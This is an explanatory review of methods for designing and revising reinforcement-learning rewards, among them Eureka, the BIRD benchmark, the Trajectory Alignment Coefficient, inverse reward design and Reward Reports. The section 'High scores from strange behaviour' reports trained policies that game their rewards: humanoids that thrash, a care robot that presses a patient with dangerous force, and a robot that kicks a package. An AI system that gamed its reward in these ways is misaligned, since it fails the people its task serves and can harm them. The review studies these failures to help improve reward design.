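1. Eureka gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the program code of the environment, leaving out any reward that came with it.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as short programs.
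3. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each reward that runs, and the task metric scores each policy.
4. Eureka keeps the reward with the best score and summarises how the task metric and each term of the reward changed during training.
5. GPT-4 uses the summary to write 16 revised rewards, and the process returns to step 3.

Writing many rewards at once guards against programming errors. If each program has a one-in-two chance of crashing, the chance that all 16 crash is about one in 65,000. The summary in step 4 helps GPT-4 find the faulty term. In the corridor, a low success rate would show only that something was wrong, whereas a summary would show the reward for the mark rising while the reward for the door stayed at zero. When Ma and colleagues removed the information about individual terms, the average normalised score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%.

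For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each, producing 400 candidate rewards. This was feasible because their simulator trained policies very quickly. OpenAI needed two months to train its Dota agent from scratch, and at that rate 400 runs in succession would take about 67 years.

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's results with those of the hand-written rewards supplied with 29 simulated robot tasks. They report that Eureka outperformed human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In the detailed results, it matched or exceeded the human rewards on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other. Those 24 tasks are 83% of the 29, so the headline figure appears to include ties.

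The comparison favoured the human rewards because the algorithm's settings had been tuned to suit them. It also favoured Eureka, which chose its reward from hundreds of candidates using the same metric that later decided the comparison. The researchers who designed the tasks wrote the human rewards, but the number of versions they tried is not reported. The result is good evidence that expert rewards can be improved, but much weaker evidence of how people would perform with the same number of training runs.

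On some tasks, Ma and colleagues also started Eureka's search from the human reward instead of from nothing. The final rewards did better than both the human originals and the ones Eureka wrote unaided, even where the human reward had been poor. Ma and colleagues hypothesize that designers generally know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into a reward, though they did not test this by searching over the weights alone. If they are right, a team's first list of terms may deserve more confidence than its first set of weights and formulas.

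Even a good reward could fail without preliminary training. To teach a simulated hand to spin a pen, Ma and colleagues first trained it to turn the pen to random positions, then used the same reward to train it on the sequence of positions that makes up a spin. The hand learned to spin the pen many times in a row, but a hand trained with that reward on the full task from the start never completed a turn.

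### Later search methods

*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes how automated search explores new rewards by storing all the rewards tried so far in a branching tree, so that the search can return to an earlier idea. It gives the language model separate instructions for changing a reward's structure and for changing its weights. The researchers report better results than Eureka and other earlier methods across 17 robot tasks.

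In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) store individual reward terms rather than whole functions. Their system combines terms that worked in different rewards, and it goes back to the previous collection of terms if every new version does clearly worse than the best so far. On 17 tasks, it beat strong earlier methods by 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation. They also found that earlier methods' performance rose and fell sharply from one round to the next.

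Eureka's published graph plots the best reward found so far, so the line can't go down even if most revisions make the reward worse. Its steady improvement therefore doesn't show that most revisions help. A person who revises a reward by hand and always trains on the latest version can end up with a worse reward than they had before.

### BIRD: six methods under the same conditions

Each of these papers tested its own method in its own set-up, so the claimed improvements are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, introduces a shared benchmark called BIRD. It describes each method as a list of settings for one common program, so researchers can change one setting at a time.

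The BIRD team compared six methods on 21 simulated tasks from four collections. MuJoCo and Meta-World contain mostly simple movement and robot-arm tasks, Assistax simulates physical care for a patient, and HumanoidBench uses a human-shaped robot. Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote all the rewards. Five of the methods tested eight rewards in each of five rounds, training 40 policies per search. The sixth, CARD, trained only four.

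REvolve did best in three of the four collections. It maintains several groups of rewards and combines promising ones within each group. RDA, which judges policies from video, beat it on HumanoidBench. No other method consistently outperformed the rest by a clear margin. CARD did worse than the others, but the gap was smaller than one would expect given that it used far fewer training runs.

The team then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

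- scoring the policy from the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward;
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback;
- using success at the task to rank the candidates;
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its work.

Even this short list may be slightly too long. If none of the 30 choices had any effect, the usual 95% intervals would still make about one of them look helpful by chance. The choices without a clear benefit surprisingly include tips on reward design, the environment's program code and feedback on individual reward terms, the last two of which were central to Eureka. The effects varied between tasks, so BIRD doesn't prove that these choices are useless. A newer language model may also need less help than GPT-4 did.

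A combination of a few simple choices worked better than any of the six existing methods. The BIRD team started from RDA, tried 24 combinations on four Meta-World tasks, and stopped when one clearly beat RDA. That combination and a variant of it ranked first and second across all 21 tasks, and still did when the team excluded the tasks used in development. The language model's rewards therefore benefited from systematic testing of the procedure around them, including choices that had little to do with the reward's wording.

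### First drafts and later revisions

Some of BIRD's results help show how much a team can gain by revising its reward. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, a language model wrote eight first drafts of the reward from the same information. All eight were valid programs, but the best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

In another experiment, the BIRD team had Eureka write 16 candidate rewards per task. The arrangements ranged from writing all 16 at once, without feedback, to writing one and revising it 15 times. The choice made little difference on seven of ten Meta-World tasks. On the other three, writing all 16 at once gave the worst results, so feedback helped there.

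This result gives only limited support to setting a reward once, because the version without feedback still trained on 16 rewards and kept the best, while a team on a long project may be able to test only one. It does suggest that a team that can do several short runs could use some of them to test independent first drafts instead of using them all to revise a single reward.

The BIRD team thinks later rounds mainly adjust coefficients, and its measurements of the distance between rewards fit this view. The team used EPIC, a measure that ignores potential-based shaping and gives 0 when two rewards have the same best policies and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. For each round, the team measured the distance between the best reward and the reference reward, the hand-written function distributed with the benchmark.

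On Meta-World, the rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were about 0.2 from the human reference reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Over five rounds of revision, the average distance rose slightly for every method, by at most 0.06. Rewards closer to the reference did not generally score better. Quite different rewards can evidently train good policies, so a team doesn't have to find one particular set of weights.

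### High scores from strange behaviour

Reference rewards are hand-written and are among the most widely reused fixed rewards. Most researchers who use a benchmark do not change them. BIRD offers some evidence about whether these rewards encourage the right behaviour.

The HumanoidBench reward for walking multiplies together scores for an upright posture, a forward speed close to one metre per second and low control effort. The reward for crawling replaces the posture score with scores for keeping the body low and staying inside a tunnel. Each term is sensible, but none describes how the arms and legs should move.

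The BIRD team examined 67 policies that had learned to walk or crawl under rewards from the search methods. Nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots thrashed about instead of walking or crawling as a person would. To check that the learning algorithm wasn't the only cause, the team wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reference reward.

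Only two people rated the videos, both of them among the study's authors, and they knew the study's purpose but not which method had produced each video. Across all tasks, their ratings agreed fairly well on whether the robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less on whether its behaviour was natural (0.54). Ratings from two people are a weak basis for fine distinctions between policies. This matters less for the main point about HumanoidBench, because few people would describe hopping backwards as walking.

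In the Assistax task of scratching a patient's itch, one policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons. That is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward that represents human preferences, so whether it counts as a success can depend on which reward researchers choose.

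*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a package delivery task for a humanoid robot. The instruction was to walk up to the package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target, but rewards written by people and by Eureka led the robot to kick or throw it. HumanoidBench's success test checks only whether the robot achieved the goal, so a throw that lands in the right place counts as a success.

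Their own method, RDA, divides the instruction into smaller steps and has a model that understands images check each step on video. The model then explains what went wrong and revises the reward. On the four HumanoidBench tasks that Lee and colleagues used, RDA succeeded about as often as Eureka and followed the instructions more closely. But another model rated how closely the policies followed the instructions, and RDA had already selected its rewards using a similar rating, so the comparison may have favoured it.

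BIRD gives a reason for caution about such ratings. The model's ratings of the videos matched human ratings well when a policy had a low benchmark score. For high-scoring policies, the model's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, while people's ratings differed by about 0.23. Some important facts, such as how hard a robot is pressing, are also hard to see on video.

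### Who chooses the score

A search for a better reward needs a way to judge which policies are better. Eureka uses the task metric supplied by the benchmark. In BIRD, most methods rank their candidates by a test of task success on Meta-World and by the reference reward on the other three collections. On those three, the search therefore looks for a new reward that trains agents to do well on the old hand-written one, which still defines what counts as a good policy even if it is a poor training signal.

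When a searched reward beats a hand-written one, the reason may be that the hand-written reward made learning difficult. Another possibility is that its designer wanted something that the score leaves out. Suppose a care robot's designer pays 10 for scratching an itch and deducts 5 for pressing too hard. A search ranks rewards only by how often the robot scratches the itch, and finds a reward with no penalty for force. If its policy succeeds 95% of the time and the designer's succeeds 85%, the search wins. If the first policy presses too hard on half its attempts and the second never does, the average values by the designer's standard are

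0.95 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 7 and 0.85 × 10 = 8.5.

The designer's intuition about the goal was sound, and the search won because the score left out part of that goal. But some hand-written rewards are wrong, since designers often write rewards whose best policies fail the designers' own task metric. Researchers can tell these cases apart by watching the policies and measuring what the score omits, but not from the size of the search method's lead.

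Some methods try to avoid a numerical score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a system that Michel Ma, Takuma Seno and others built in 2025 for racing in Gran Turismo. One model describes pairs of video clips of trained agents, and another chooses the better driver in each pair. The system ranks the agents from these choices, and a person comments on the winner before the next round. This could suit a goal such as good racing manners, which the GT Sophy team found hard to express as a formula. But the models' choices act as the score, and people still have to decide what criteria the models should use.

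The Dota 2 team wanted to win games, so it could easily have chosen win rate as the score for comparing reward functions. A search using that score might have found better rewards for gold or towers without changing the team's goal.

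## Tools for checking, revising and recording a reward

An automated search for better rewards needs hundreds of training runs, too many for a project whose runs take two months each. Researchers have proposed aids that need less computation and that check a reward before training, guide its revision or keep a record of it. Most tests of these aids so far have been small, and few involved people designing a reward for a goal of their own.

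### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

The sanity checks for driving rewards can show that a reward is wrong, but not how wrong it is. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is a record of what an agent did and encountered from start to finish. A person ranks a set of trajectories from best to worst, a program ranks the same set by return, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree.

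The coefficient is a version of Kendall's τ, the measure that Booth and colleagues used, and also runs from −1 to 1. Let P be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q the number that they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y those that tie only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

In the paper's example, a car that arrives safely gets a return of 10, a car that stays parked gets 0, and a car that crashes gets −50. A fourth option is a gamble that ends in a safe arrival 90% of the time and a crash 10% of the time. Its expected return is

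0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

The reward therefore ranks the options as safe arrival, gamble, parked, crash. Most people would rather stay parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash, so they would swap the middle two. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of options, so with no ties, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

A designer could correct the order by changing the return for a crash to −100, which makes the gamble worth −1 and raises the coefficient to 1. But a coefficient of 1 covers only the behaviours that the person ranked. The corrected reward still favours driving when the risk of a crash is one in twenty, because 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 is 4.5.

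The coefficient also gives every disagreement the same weight. Suppose another reward ranks staying parked above arriving safely but otherwise agrees with the person. It also scores 0.67, although a car trained on it would never set off. A designer therefore needs to see which pairs are in the wrong order as well as the score.

Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient. Neither does potential-based shaping, if the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or distribution of states. Unlike some other measures, the method doesn't need a second, trusted reward. To get a varied set of trajectories, Muslimani and colleagues recorded agents partly trained on different rewards. In the Hungry Thirsty grid world, scores based on 12 trajectories closely tracked scores based on 1,200.

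The researchers tested the coefficient with 11 people who had experience of reinforcement learning. Participants saw two rewards for Hungry Thirsty at a time and had to pick the one that better matched a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. A choice counted as successful if agents trained on that reward did better on the task metric. Participants succeeded 65% of the time with the rewards alone, 93% with the coefficient added, and 95% with both the coefficient and a chart of the rankings. Their average time fell from about 11 minutes with the rewards alone to between five and seven with the coefficient, but this difference was not statistically significant. The times also exclude the work an expert would need to do to rank the trajectories.

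The researchers in this study produced the ranking from the task metric rather than asking an expert, and they used the same metric to decide which reward was better. The coefficient therefore gave participants a strong hint about the right answer. The study shows that people can use such a hint, and that agreement on a few trajectories predicts training results in this grid. It doesn't show how well the method works with the less consistent judgements of a real expert.

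### Tuning eight weights

A second study used human judgements and a harder task. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight reward weights in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers had chosen the better landing in each of 148 pairs of video clips, and participants could study 15 of these pairs. Whenever participants changed a weight, they saw the new returns for both clips in each pair. Six of them also saw the coefficient.

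The researchers then trained agents on each person's final reward. Agents trained on rewards from the group that had the coefficient landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other group. Training on the reward supplied with the environment resulted in 100%.

The control group had only five people, with an average success rate of 20% and a standard error of 20 percentage points. Their rates could vary that much only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person's reward had worked as well, the average would have roughly doubled. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but on a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08.

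Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it. None of these changes required training, because a program can recalculate the returns of recorded trajectories almost immediately. That makes the coefficient practical for a run lasting months. A team could have its experts rank a library of recorded games once, then rescore the library before making each proposed edit. As the agent improved, the team would need to add recordings of new kinds of play.

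A reward can score highly and still be hard for an agent to learn from. A reward for winning alone ranks every won game above every lost one, but OpenAI's Dota agent learned from it much more slowly than from the shaped reward.

Because people needed so many attempts, Muslimani and colleagues also had a computer fit the weights. The coefficient itself is hard to optimise, since it stays constant until a pair changes order and then jumps. Their substitute, Soft-TAC, averages

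tanh(α × (return of the preferred trajectory − return of the other))

over all pairs. The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and a larger α makes the rise steeper. The function levels off at both ends, so a pair that the reward gets badly wrong, perhaps because a person mislabelled it, has little influence on the weights. In Lunar Lander, the fitted weights led to success in 70% of attempts, against 50% for a standard fitting method, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

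In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the researchers kept the hand-written reward terms and fitted only the weight for progress along the track, using 1,429 comparisons that favoured the shorter lap time. The weight rose from 1 to 7, and the average best lap fell from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds. This fits what Eureka's developers suggested, that designers choose which quantities to reward more reliably than they choose the weights. But the default weight may have suited purposes other than a fast solo lap, and lap times are much easier to compare than sportsmanship.

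### From objectives to weights

The coefficient is used to evaluate an existing reward function. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a procedure for writing one, intended for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning.

The designer first lists the aims of the task and asks why each one matters. Someone who wants a car to avoid tolls and save fuel may find that both aims are ways to save money. The designer then finds something measurable for each underlying aim, such as the price of the trip.

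The second step uses a diagram of causes and effects to remove redundant measurements. The reward covers an outcome if it includes that outcome directly or covers all of its causes. In an invented example, hard braking is the only cause of both passenger discomfort and brake wear. Measuring braking costs 2, discomfort 5 and brake wear 3, so the designer can measure braking alone for 2 instead of the other two for 8. For larger diagrams, a standard network algorithm finds the cheapest set of measurements.

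How well this substitution works depends on how accurate the diagram is. If potholes also cause discomfort, a reward based on braking misses part of what matters to passengers. The substitution also rewards a way of driving instead of an outcome, a problem the first of the eight sanity checks is meant to catch.

The third step is to set the weights by asking a person to choose between imaginary outcomes. Suppose a saved minute has weight m and a saved pound has weight p. If the person would pay £4 to save ten minutes, then 10m is more than 4p, so m is more than 0.4p. If they would not pay £6, m is less than 0.6p. Each new question tests a value near the middle of the remaining range.

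With n terms, an initial range of size R and an acceptable error of ε, the number of questions grows in proportion to

n × log(nR/ε).

With 20 terms (about as many as in OpenAI's Dota table), a range of 1, an error of 0.01 and base-2 logarithms, the formula gives about 220. The true number could be several times larger or smaller, because the formula leaves out a constant factor.

Shi and Knox point out that the answers can never contradict one another, because each question divides the weights that are still possible. But this also hides mistakes, since a careless answer fits the earlier ones as well as a careful one and permanently excludes the correct weights. The procedure also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum, but a Dota player may find it hard to say how much gold a tower is worth without knowing the state of the game.

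A team could do all this before a long run without training anything. But so far the framework consists of an argument, worked examples and proofs. The paper reports no user study and no agent trained on a reward the procedure produced.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Even a careful designer can forget something, as Alice forgot lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design for such cases. The robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environments she had in mind, rather than as a complete statement of the goal.

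The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in training. Let w* be the weights of the true reward, and let φ̃ record what the robot encounters, such as squares of grass and dirt, when it follows the written reward in the training environment. The probability that a designer would write that reward is then proportional to

exp(β w*·φ̃).

The product w*·φ̃ is the true value of the resulting behaviour, and β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around. The probability that a candidate w is the true reward is proportional to

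P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where P(w) is its probability beforehand and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward that the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) prevents a candidate from gaining an advantage merely by giving every behaviour a high score. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes, the candidates need not have the same form as the written reward.

Suppose three candidate reward functions are equally likely and differ only in whether a square of lava is worth −10, 0 or 10. The training map has no lava, so the robot's behaviour there has the same value under all three, and they remain equally likely. Later the robot can save four steps, each worth 1, by crossing one square of lava. Compared with going round, crossing is worth −6, 4 or 14. The average is 4, so a robot that maximised expected reward would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot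 choose the path with the best worst case. It goes round, because that is worth 0 under every candidate and crossing could be worth −6.

They tested this in a simulated grid where lava covered 5% of the test maps and none of the training map. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally, even when the robots had no lava detector, only raw sensor readings that lava affected. The benefit was smaller when the written reward relied on a program that sorted every square into a familiar terrain type, since that program could mistake lava for the target.

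The tests involved no human designers. The researchers drew the written rewards at random in the simpler tests and set the values themselves in the harder ones. Real designers' mistakes may not fit the model, which assumes that the written reward works fairly well in training. Many participants in the Hungry Thirsty study wrote rewards whose best policies failed at the task. If the written reward produces bad behaviour in training, the method will treat that behaviour as evidence of what the designer wants.

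Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. They suggest that it should ask the designer about new situations. A slow-moving robot could do this, but an agent that plays thousands of games at once could not. An agent that must discover new strategies could also learn very little if it avoided everything unfamiliar.

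The calculation is a further obstacle in a long project because it requires finding the best behaviour for many possible written rewards. This takes little time in a small grid but could require a separate training run for each reward in a game like Dota. A team could still use the underlying idea by recording which situations it had in mind when it set each weight. When the agent starts to reach other situations, the team knows which weights to re-examine.

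### One reward for each environment

Designers often correct a reward for one environment and find that it no longer works in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) had people write a separate reward for each environment, then combined the rewards. Averaging the weights would not work, because the rewards can be on different scales. A designer might penalise grass by 2 in one environment and by 20 in another where every other weight is also ten times as large. Their method instead uses the same inference as inverse reward design to find a common reward that explains the behaviour each separate reward produces in its own environment.

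"Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer" compared writing a single reward for all environments with writing a separate one for each. The researchers recruited 30 people online to set rewards for a grid world with five environments, and 60 to set four weights for a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Each participant tried both approaches. Separate rewards took 51.4% less time to write on average. In new environments, they also led to 69.8% lower regret, the amount of true reward that a robot loses by not following the best path. Separate design still did better when the researchers applied their statistical method for inferring the true reward to the single reward as well, so the advantage did not come only from the method.

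In further grid-world experiments, the average reductions were smaller, at 25.7% in time and 43.6% in regret. The approach helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. When all five were present, it did about as well as writing a single reward, because the designer had to balance all five at once anyway. With three, seven or nine environments instead of five, regret was still lower, but the difference in time was not statistically significant.

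The researchers showed participants the ideal path and asked them to find weights that produced it, so participants did not have to decide what they wanted. A designer who knows the ideal path has already solved much of the problem, and nobody could have drawn one for Dota. A quick planning program also showed participants the effect of their weights, whereas a reinforcement-learning team would have to train an agent to see the effect of each change.

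The approach therefore suits a robot with a fast planner better than a months-long training run. Sony's racing team did set separate weights for its three tracks, but it also trained separate agents, so it didn't need a common reward.

### Changing a reward during training

The methods above don't address what happens to a partly trained agent when its reward changes. Bahrpeyma's review compares twelve families of methods that adapt the learning signal during training. It distinguishes a rule that changes from a fixed rule that gives different rewards in different situations. By this distinction, OpenAI revised its reward when it raised the team spirit parameter over the course of training, but not when it shrank rewards over the course of a game, because the shrinking factor depended only on the game clock.

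The review also distinguishes adding a term to the task reward from replacing the reward. The standard guarantees for potential-based shaping apply directly only to additions. Either way, they wouldn't cover most edits to a hand-written table, since few of its terms are true potentials.

According to Bahrpeyma, researchers still don't know how the speed of reward changes affects the stability of learning. But an edit to a rare reward should disrupt the agent's estimates of future return less than an equal edit to a reward it receives on every step.

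A team that changes the reward must also decide whether to keep training the existing agent or start again. The simulated tokamak experiments come close to testing this directly. Switching to the strict reward partway through worked better than starting with it on the snowflake task, but tightening the reward gradually worked worse on the easier task. Continuing with the existing agent therefore seems better when an untrained agent would struggle to learn from the new reward.

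In both experiments, though, the researchers had planned the change and knew which reward they wanted at the end. They didn't test what happens when a team corrects the reward to remove a bad habit that an agent has spent months learning. OpenAI's Rerun doesn't resolve this question either, because it differed from the original run in much more than starting from scratch.

In the middle of a long run, a team can compare an old and a new reward by copying the agent and training one copy on each, which takes less computation than training new agents from scratch. The team then uses the task metric to see which copy improves more. Neither copy needs surgery (changes to fit a new network or environment), since only the reward differs. Training both copies doubles the computation while the comparison lasts, and the result can favour the old reward if the comparison ends before the other copy has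 adjusted. The comparison also can't show how well a new agent would have learned from the new reward.

### Reward Reports

Such comparisons are of little use later if nobody records them. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) proposed a document that developers would update throughout a system's life in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*. They wanted it to support outside oversight of reinforcement learning in safety-critical areas and named trade regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups as its main policy audiences.

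Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a form with six sections: basic details, the purpose of the system, the people and institutions it affects, its implementation, its evaluation and its maintenance. Developers explain how they built the reward, whether they tuned it to produce a particular behaviour, and how they chose the relative size of its terms. They also list measures they used for tuning but left out of the reward, along with known cases of reward hacking in the same field.

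In the maintenance section, developers state how often they will review the report and which events will trigger an extra review, such as a safety measure crossing a set limit. A changelog records when they updated the system, why, and what they learned.

A log of this kind would have resolved several questions about OpenAI Five, such as whether the team really reversed the sign of the last-hit reward, and why. However, the form calls for descriptions of updates but does not specifically require the old and new values, so a team could complete it without recording enough detail to reproduce the reward. Saving the reward code with every stored copy of the agent would preserve that detail with almost no extra work.

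Much of the form concerns systems that affect the public. Its questions about how users can contest a decision, for example, matter for a video recommender but hardly apply to a game-playing agent. Completing every section takes staff time, and companies may not want to publish details of their rewards. Developers may also be less frank about failed experiments in a document for regulators than in their own notes. A long-running project could reasonably fill in only the sections on the reward, its evaluation and its changes.

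It is unclear how many teams have adopted Reward Reports. Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reports for DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens, the traffic-control project Project Flow and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. They worked with BlenderBot 3's designers on that report, which is some evidence that a company will cooperate. They also set up a public collection that others can add to. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) discusses the form as an example of documentation that continues after release, but this isn't evidence that teams use it. The examples show that the form can accommodate quite different systems, but not whether a team under pressure would keep its changelog up to date for months, or whether doing so would improve its revisions.
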